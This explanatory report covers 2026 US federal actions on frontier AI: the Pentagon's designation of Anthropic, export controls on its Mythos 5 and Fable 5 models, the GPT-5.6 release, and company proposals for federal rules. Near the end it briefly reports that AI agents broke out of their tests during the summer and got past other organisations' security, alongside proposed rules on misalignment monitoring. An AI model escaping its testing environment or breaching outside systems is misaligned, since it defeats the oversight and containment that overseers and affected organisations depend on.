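# Industry calls for common federal safety rules for advanced AI, by executive order or by statute

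## What would predictable federal rules for advanced AI look like?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. During 2026 the federal government restricted Anthropic's newest models and delayed one of OpenAI's, making a separate decision about each company. Leading frontier developers (the companies that train such models) asked for one federal process that would apply to all of them. The President could set it up by executive order, or Congress could do so by statute. The developers want the process to be predictable, so that they know in advance which rules apply, who decides, how long a decision takes and whether the rules will last.

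A developer with a finished model in early July 2026 knew none of this. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order (the June 2026 order) that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before the public can use it. A month later, officials were still negotiating the release standards with the companies (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). In the meantime, the government had used export controls, which require a licence before foreign persons can access a technology, against two Anthropic models.

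Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes what the two companies went through: export control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with agencies that were "sometimes at odds". Government and industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its built-in safeguards. One anonymous person familiar with the events told Axios that such a scale might have averted the export controls on Anthropic, but that is speculation. After OpenAI announced the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model, the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, so the next company could not tell whether it needed approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive", while Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, saw "far too much confusion". Both can be right, since a negotiation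 can go well for one company while others learn very little from it about what to expect.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing AI. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics, or the date when companies would start using it. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies that took part in the talks presumably knew more about the framework than newcomers did.

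### Four kinds of instrument

Governments and companies can set expectations for AI developers in four main ways, which differ in who can set the expectations and who can undo them.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes alone, with its rivals or with a government, and can withdraw without breaking a law. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Voluntary measures can still be hard to refuse. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* calls the review under the June 2026 order voluntary "on paper" because firms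 with federal contracts may have to take part.

An executive order is a President's instruction to executive branch officials to take or stop some action. Each order cites the legal authority for it, according to Ballotpedia's *Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence*. The President can issue an order without a vote in Congress, and the same President or a later one can revoke it just as easily. Congress can override an order by statute, and a court can block one that exceeds the President's powers. An order can also change quickly before the President signs it. In late May 2026, the White House cancelled the signing of a draft AI order after an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures, and Trump signed a revised but nearly identical text days later (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

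An agency rule is binding law that a federal agency writes under a power Congress has given it. In the usual procedure, called rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final text with its reasons. It normally has to repeat these steps to withdraw the rule. Courts can strike a rule down if the agency exceeded its power or reasoned badly, and Congress can repeal it. Agencies can move faster with an interim rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued one on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres.

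A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that Congress passes over a veto with two thirds of each house. Only another statute can repeal it, although a court can hold it unconstitutional. That makes it the hardest of the four to obtain and to remove. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but the margins that Lau and colleagues give (at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate) fall short of two thirds, so a Democratic bill in 2027 will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. A statute can also be temporary. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have displaced state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Statutes tend to leave the detail to an agency, and developers then have to wait for the rulemaking to know what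 to do.

The export controls on Anthropic fit none of these descriptions. Officials imposed them through a directive about particular models, using an old power whose limits were written down. Much of the unpredictability of 2026 arose because no published rule specified when the government would use that power on an AI model.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, treats the new name as one sign of a wider retreat from the word "safety" in official language.

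CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and the Trump administration kept them on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Developers hand over models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The evaluations are meant to inform the government and prompt "voluntary product improvements". NIST's description does not mention any power for CAISI to stop a release.

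CAISI's standing is uncertain too. The Commerce Secretary made it the industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. A month later, Trump's June 2026 order assigned the decision on which models count as covered to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists NIST among the bodies to consult but does not name CAISI. CAISI is also short of money. Axios gives its budget as $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks it needs $84 million a year for its tasks under the administration's AI plan. A House bill co-written by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish CAISI by statute with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое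 регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can shrink the centre or give its work to another body.

### Six questions for any rule

A developer that wants to plan a release needs answers to six questions.

1. Does the rule cover this model? Lawmakers can draw the line by the computing power used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains, and a company can estimate that number before training begins. Officials can also draw the line by what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain until they have tested it.

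2. What test must it pass? An answer needs both a measurement and a pass mark. A demand that a model resist jailbreaks is of little use to an engineer who does not know which jailbreaks count, or how many.

3. Who decides, and can the decision be challenged? A company wants one named official and somewhere to appeal. The June 2026 order supplies the official, for the question of coverage, and expressly creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

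4. How long does it take? A deadline is worth most when the developer also knows what follows if the government misses it. If silence counts as consent, the company can fix a launch date. Otherwise the deadline is closer to a forecast.

5. Will the rule hold next year? Companies plan data centres, training runs and safety teams well ahead of a launch. The choice of instrument matters most here, along with elections and budgets.

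6. Do rivals face the same rule? Officials with wide discretion can be lenient to one company and harsh to another. Under the June 2026 order the government may help to choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such powers could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which repeats his warning, notes that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that Anthropic is fighting in court.

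One instrument can do well on some of these and badly on others. The signatories of the White House Accord promise the same four layers of control: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is fairly clear on timing. Each signatory aims to have hired its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have held the committee's first compliance review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord specifies almost nothing about testing. It neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a single method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes, so two companies could satisfy it with audits of very different rigour. It does poorly on durability because any signatory may leave. Equal treatment extends only to the signatories, which do not include Microsoft,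 although Microsoft agreed to CAISI testing in May.

### Predictability, strictness and safety

A predictable rule can be strict. If Congress banned the release of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the rule would be extremely strict, but a developer would know before buying any chips whether it could release a planned model. Other strict proposals are less predictable. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence partly by the ability to accelerate AI research and development, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about how much acceleration is enough to meet that definition. Lenient rules can also be unclear.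 The June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing under its review provisions, but the benchmark that determines which models it covers is classified.

Predictable rules do not necessarily make AI safe. A law that only required developers to publish their own safety plans would be predictable and cheap to follow, but a company with a weak plan would comply as fully as one with a strong plan. When Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he promised both protection from catastrophic risk and "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Evidence that the Act's rules are clear would not show that they protect against catastrophic risk.

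The two aims can conflict. Anthropic's Mythos model, released to a restricted group in April 2026, reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and CSIS notes that the existing voluntary frameworks had not anticipated a model of that kind. If lawmakers fix every test in advance, they will miss the next unexpected capability. For that reason, even the FRONTIER Act contains an open-ended power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Keeping tests secret can also be defended, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Flexibility and secrecy may justify some loss of predictability. Uncertainty about who decides, or how long the decision will take, is much harder to defend, because a government can settle both without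 knowing anything about the next model.

### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

Most of the dates below follow CSIS for the states and the White House, and Broadband Breakfast for Congress.

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order under which AI companies must share safety test results with the government.
- 2024: The US AI Safety Institute begins its testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI.
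- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes S.B. 1047, a strict bill on frontier models.
- January 2025: President Trump returns to office and sets about removing Biden's AI policies.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- July 2025: The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan.
- September 2025: Newsom signs S.B. 53, a lighter transparency law for frontier developers.
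- 11 December 2025: Trump orders the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act on frontier models.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- April 2026: Anthropic releases Mythos to a restricted group.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
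- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the June 2026 order.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a draft bill out that would displace state AI laws for three years.
- 12 June 2026: The government issues an export control directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- July 2026: OpenAI announces the wide release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the government.
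- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- 3 August 2026: The White House says that its voluntary testing framework is final and does not publish it.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend a federal role, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).
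- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan outlines a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand.
- 3 December 2026: Officials and the accord's signatories agree on dates for auditors, controls and board reviews.

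## What happened when Washington handled each company separately?

The first clash of 2026 between the federal government and a frontier AI developer was over a contract. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its Claude AI models, and labelled the company a supply chain risk when it refused. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's newest models on other grounds. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Different officials handled each case, using procurement law and then export law against Anthropic but only making a request of OpenAI.

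### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic had been good until the winter. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Before March 2026, the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk in the company.

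In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them.

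He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump used a social media post to direct every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letters are dated 3 March. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) that the government had never before designated an American company in this way. Anthropic (2026) stated in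 a court brief that it received one notice on 4 March and the formal determination on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had deployed it. Government lawyers later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They argued instead that the government could not trust Anthropic, citing its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael gave a simpler reason on television on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, so the weapons makers who supply the Pentagon cannot depend on its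 software. The restrictions he described are broader than the two that Lin found the parties still disputed.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. The statutes define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may do the same or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

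Anthropic won its challenge to the "supply chain risk" designation under section 3252. Lin blocked the designation in March while the case went on, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported, and the government appealed. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She held that the company was not an adversary in the statute's sense, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech, and that officials should have heard from the company before acting. The Pentagon could still choose another vendor by lawful means, MeriTalk noted.

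On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused Anthropic's request under the 2018 Act to suspend the designation while the court considered the case. The judges did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during the war with Iran, according to their statement in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon reviewed the designation in early June and upheld it, and Anthropic complained that it had learned of this late, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

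On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates its product's design by training Claude to decline certain tasks. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

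Because the definitions differ, both courts can be right about the statutes. They disagree more sharply about why the Pentagon acted. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and that his department kept negotiating with the company afterwards. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of it. Katsas attributed the Pentagon's actions to a failed contract negotiation, reasoning that it had tolerated years of public advocacy from Anthropic and kept trying to buy from it. His account explains well why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, but explains less well why Hegseth banned contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, which was at issue in Lin's case.

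The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thinks that the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does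 not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

Contractors have to work out what counts as Pentagon work. The ban covers products they use "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review asks whether that includes a Claude-based accounting tool that a contractor uses across its whole business. Some firms may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. The ruling could reach far beyond AI, since any supplier that can push software updates or cut off a nonpaying customer has some ability to manipulate a product or deny access to it. The technology trade association CCIA made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so each could in principle meet the court's definition. Developers have no published standard for when officials will use this power.

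The Pentagon also has a problem with predictability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects that commanders cannot plan around a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. This is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Lin's judgment allows, but a weaker reason for penalties that affect the vendor's other business.

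### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While the Pentagon was defending the designation, other officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May and said the whole government was handling it. Anthropic then released Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5.

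On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Both accounts can be accurate if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

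The evidence was apparently a jailbreak. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells access to Claude through its cloud business, had reported a way around the models' safeguards. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Anthropic examined a demonstration and replied that it exposed only minor weaknesses of a kind found in other widely available AI systems. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Even if it was correct, a small gap in safeguards can matter more in a very capable model than in a weaker one, because the model can do more damage once someone gets past them. But if other models of similar capability had the same flaw, restricting two of Anthropic's left most of the problem in place. Neither side has published enough to settle the matter.

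The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement as reported in CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. It did not order a general shutdown. But an online service can usually identify only the country a user is connecting from, not the user's citizenship, so Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

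In its public statement, Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but it wanted officials to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on a list attached to his letter, and to both their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he found the safeguards appropriate for this purpose. The list included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The licence requirement still applied to everyone else, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

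Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models altogether. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", meaning the risks that a product ends up with a user the government wants to keep it from. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) adds that Lutnick described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. His letter, which Reuters saw, tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic. DW reports that the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. A rival could learn from this that cooperation helps, but not how much security work would have been enough.

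### How a letter can impose a licence requirement

A company normally finds out whether it needs an export licence by checking its product, the destination and the buyer against published lists in the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, can also tell a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, because officials see an unacceptable risk that it will be diverted to certain uses or users. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS sent Nvidia one in 2022 about its most advanced AI chips. The laws that Lutnick cited concern civilian technology with possible intelligence uses, which fits the part of the regulations on military intelligence users abroad.

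The letter itself notifies the company that it needs a licence, and the requirement can take effect at once. BIS does not have to publish the letter, invite comments or hear the company first. The company can then apply for licences, and the government normally has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. The company can also appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS, but the control stays in force unless he suspends it. An appeal by Anthropic would therefore have gone to a subordinate of the man who signed the letter. Courts offer less help than they do against the Pentagon, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the general statute under which companies challenge federal agencies. Anthropic's win in California rested partly on that statute. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

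Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary, defended the procedure before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He told members that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He may well be right about the law, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review ordinary licence applications and object to them. Without a similar step here, no other department had a routine opportunity to ask whether the jailbreak was serious, or whether Anthropic could tell its foreign users from its American ones.

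Using this power on an AI model is also legally doubtful because giving customers access to the model may not count as an export. Under the regulations, a company exports something when it sends it out of the country, or when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person, even one inside the United States (a "deemed export"). If Anthropic had sent a copy of Mythos 5 to a laboratory abroad, that would plainly have been an export. But a customer who types a question into Claude receives only an answer, while the model stays on a server. Commerce Department guidance going back to 2009 treats providing remote computing power as a service, which is not in itself an export. On that reading, Lutnick could require a licence for copies of the model but perhaps not for ordinary use of it. The government's best reply is that access to a model good enough at hacking can give a foreign intelligence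 service much of what a copy would. However, the regulations depend on what a company transfers, not on how dangerous the access is. Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, before any court had decided the point. Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models, so developers can hardly treat it as settled practice.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

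OpenAI had the advantage of seeing what had happened to Anthropic. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed the model at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect to need officials' approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

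The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In a memo reported by Quartz (2026), Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview. He hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, who broke the story for The Information, saw growing confusion in the industry about what the government wanted from these reviews.

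The preview began on 26 June, the same day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5. About 20 organisations had access, but OpenAI did not name them publicly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI supplied names to the government, which responded to them. Amazon was involved here too, because its Bedrock cloud platform was one of the ways to access the preview.

Based on its own tests, OpenAI had not put the model in its highest category of cyber risk. Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models, found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce one that worked. OpenAI had also spent 700,000 hours of processor time attacking its own system to find weaknesses, and planned two more weeks of testing by people. Although OpenAI was testing its own product, the results show that the government asked for restrictions on a model below the level OpenAI treats as critical. The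 government did not publish a level of its own.

Altman objected to the government picking the customers. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become normal. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the limits, and the model went on wide release. A White House official disputed that the administration had given a "green light", because OpenAI needed no such permission. Altman later praised the process despite his objection, having released the model roughly when he had hoped to.

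No law required OpenAI to wait, as the White House correctly said. But Altman received the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market with a single letter. The Decoder wrote that the episode showed "just how voluntary that review really is". A company in that position would reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused, and the government had not published an answer.

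### The two releases compared

For each of the two releases, the table covers the six questions a developer needs answered. It omits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because that dispute was over contract terms and no model was awaiting release.

| Question | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover this model? | A letter named the two models. No published threshold. | A request named the model. No published threshold. |
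| What test must it pass? | An official judgement of "diversion risks", with no published pass mark. | More security testing, with no published pass mark. |
| Who decides, and can the company challenge the decision? | The Commerce Secretary. Appeal inside his department, and limited access to the courts. | Two White House offices. No formal decision to appeal. |
| How long does it take? | No published deadline. 14 days to partial release, 18 to full release. | No published deadline. Limits lifted about 12 days after the preview began. |
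| Will the rule hold next year? | Withdrawn by letter. Another letter could restore it. | A temporary arrangement. Officials could make the same request again. |
| Do rivals face the same rule? | No. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic alone. | No. The request concerned one OpenAI launch. |

Officials can argue that they faced an unusual problem with very little time. Agencies were still designing the testing framework under the June 2026 order when these models arrived. If foreign intelligence services could have used Mythos 5 to break into American networks, a month of public comment might have been too long to wait. Both sets of limits also ended within three weeks, and OpenAI itself described its staggered release as a transitional step. But officials could have acted quickly and still given Anthropic their technical reasons, in confidence if necessary.

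Some of the difference in treatment may have been reasonable. Customers were already using Anthropic's models when the government stepped in, but OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6. Delaying a launch is easier than withdrawing a product, and may take only a request. Officials also had a reported jailbreak in Anthropic's case, while public accounts of GPT-5.6 describe only a general wish for more testing. The order in which Anthropic's models came back also makes some sense, because it is easier to prevent diversion among an approved list of organisations than among Fable 5 users worldwide.

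The government's choice of restriction is harder to explain by differences between the models. A foreign intelligence service that wanted help with hacking would presumably have been interested in GPT-5.6 as well. For that model, the government settled on a short list of approved customers, which OpenAI could manage. Anthropic had to sort its users by nationality, which it could not do, so Americans lost access under an order meant to keep the models from foreigners. When Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 two weeks later, he also used a list of approved organisations. The government may have had a reason not to start with a list on 12 June, but it has not given one.

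The timing also invited suspicion because Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when Lutnick wrote his letter. Lin later found that other officials had retaliated against the company. No public evidence shows that the Commerce Department acted from the same motive, and a reported jailbreak is enough, on its face, to explain what it did. Without a published standard to compare the two companies' models against, outsiders had to take the government's word.

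## What do the companies want, and where do they disagree?

OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for common federal rules before the government restricted their models in June 2026. OpenAI's plan is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the June 2026 order. Anthropic's came out on 10 June, two days before the export control directive. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a third on 14 July. All three plans would have outsiders test the most capable models before release and would leave less capable models alone. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* calls this the first time the heads of the three companies had put such similar proposals in writing. The companies still disagree about who should make the final decision when a model does badly in a test.

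The companies also differ on how the rules should be made. OpenAI has asked both the President and Congress to act, while Anthropic has asked only for a statute. Both want any binding duties to come from Congress. Hassabis's plan could begin without action from the President or Congress, because companies would take part voluntarily.

### OpenAI: government tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI a permanent institution with its own funding and legal powers. Once the centre has enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

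The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A company could therefore fix a launch date before it handed anything over, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could do in June. But an overstretched CAISI would let untested models through. OpenAI tries to avoid this by delaying the requirement until CAISI is ready, though Congress could then put off mandatory testing for years by underfunding CAISI.

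The blueprint also includes duties that apply whether or not a developer is releasing a model. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety rules. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically look inside the companies for signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI. Federal agencies could not use frontier models that had skipped a recognised evaluation, which would give developers that want government customers a commercial reason to cooperate.

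The White House's request to delay GPT-5.6 gave OpenAI a more immediate complaint. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), published a week after the limits ended, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that officials were testing models before they had finished designing the framework for doing so. He called this understandable but wanted "a consistent and repeatable approach". He welcomed the administration's plan to set testing standards, timelines and processes by early August, and argued that a federal law remained essential. OpenAI had already sought a change to the President's order that Trump could make without Congress. According to SiliconANGLE, Lehane told Politico that the company was pleased with the order but would press Trump to give the evaluations to CAISI.

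OpenAI took a more urgent position on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He promised that OpenAI would support serious bills even if it would have written them differently. He also proposed new requirements in response to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of their tests. Developers would have to monitor their models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended. If a model got past another organisation's security during development and reached its protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

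NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes the post as a reversal by a company that had resisted regulation. That is a fair description of OpenAI's position on state law. In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) recommended that the state avoid requirements that duplicated federal testing and the European Union's code of practice. The company originally opposed the state's S.B. 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, but by August 2026 it was asking California to add to that law (Fortune, 2026). In September it endorsed four more California bills, including some it had lobbied against. Its position on federal law changed less, because the June blueprint had already proposed mandatory evaluations.

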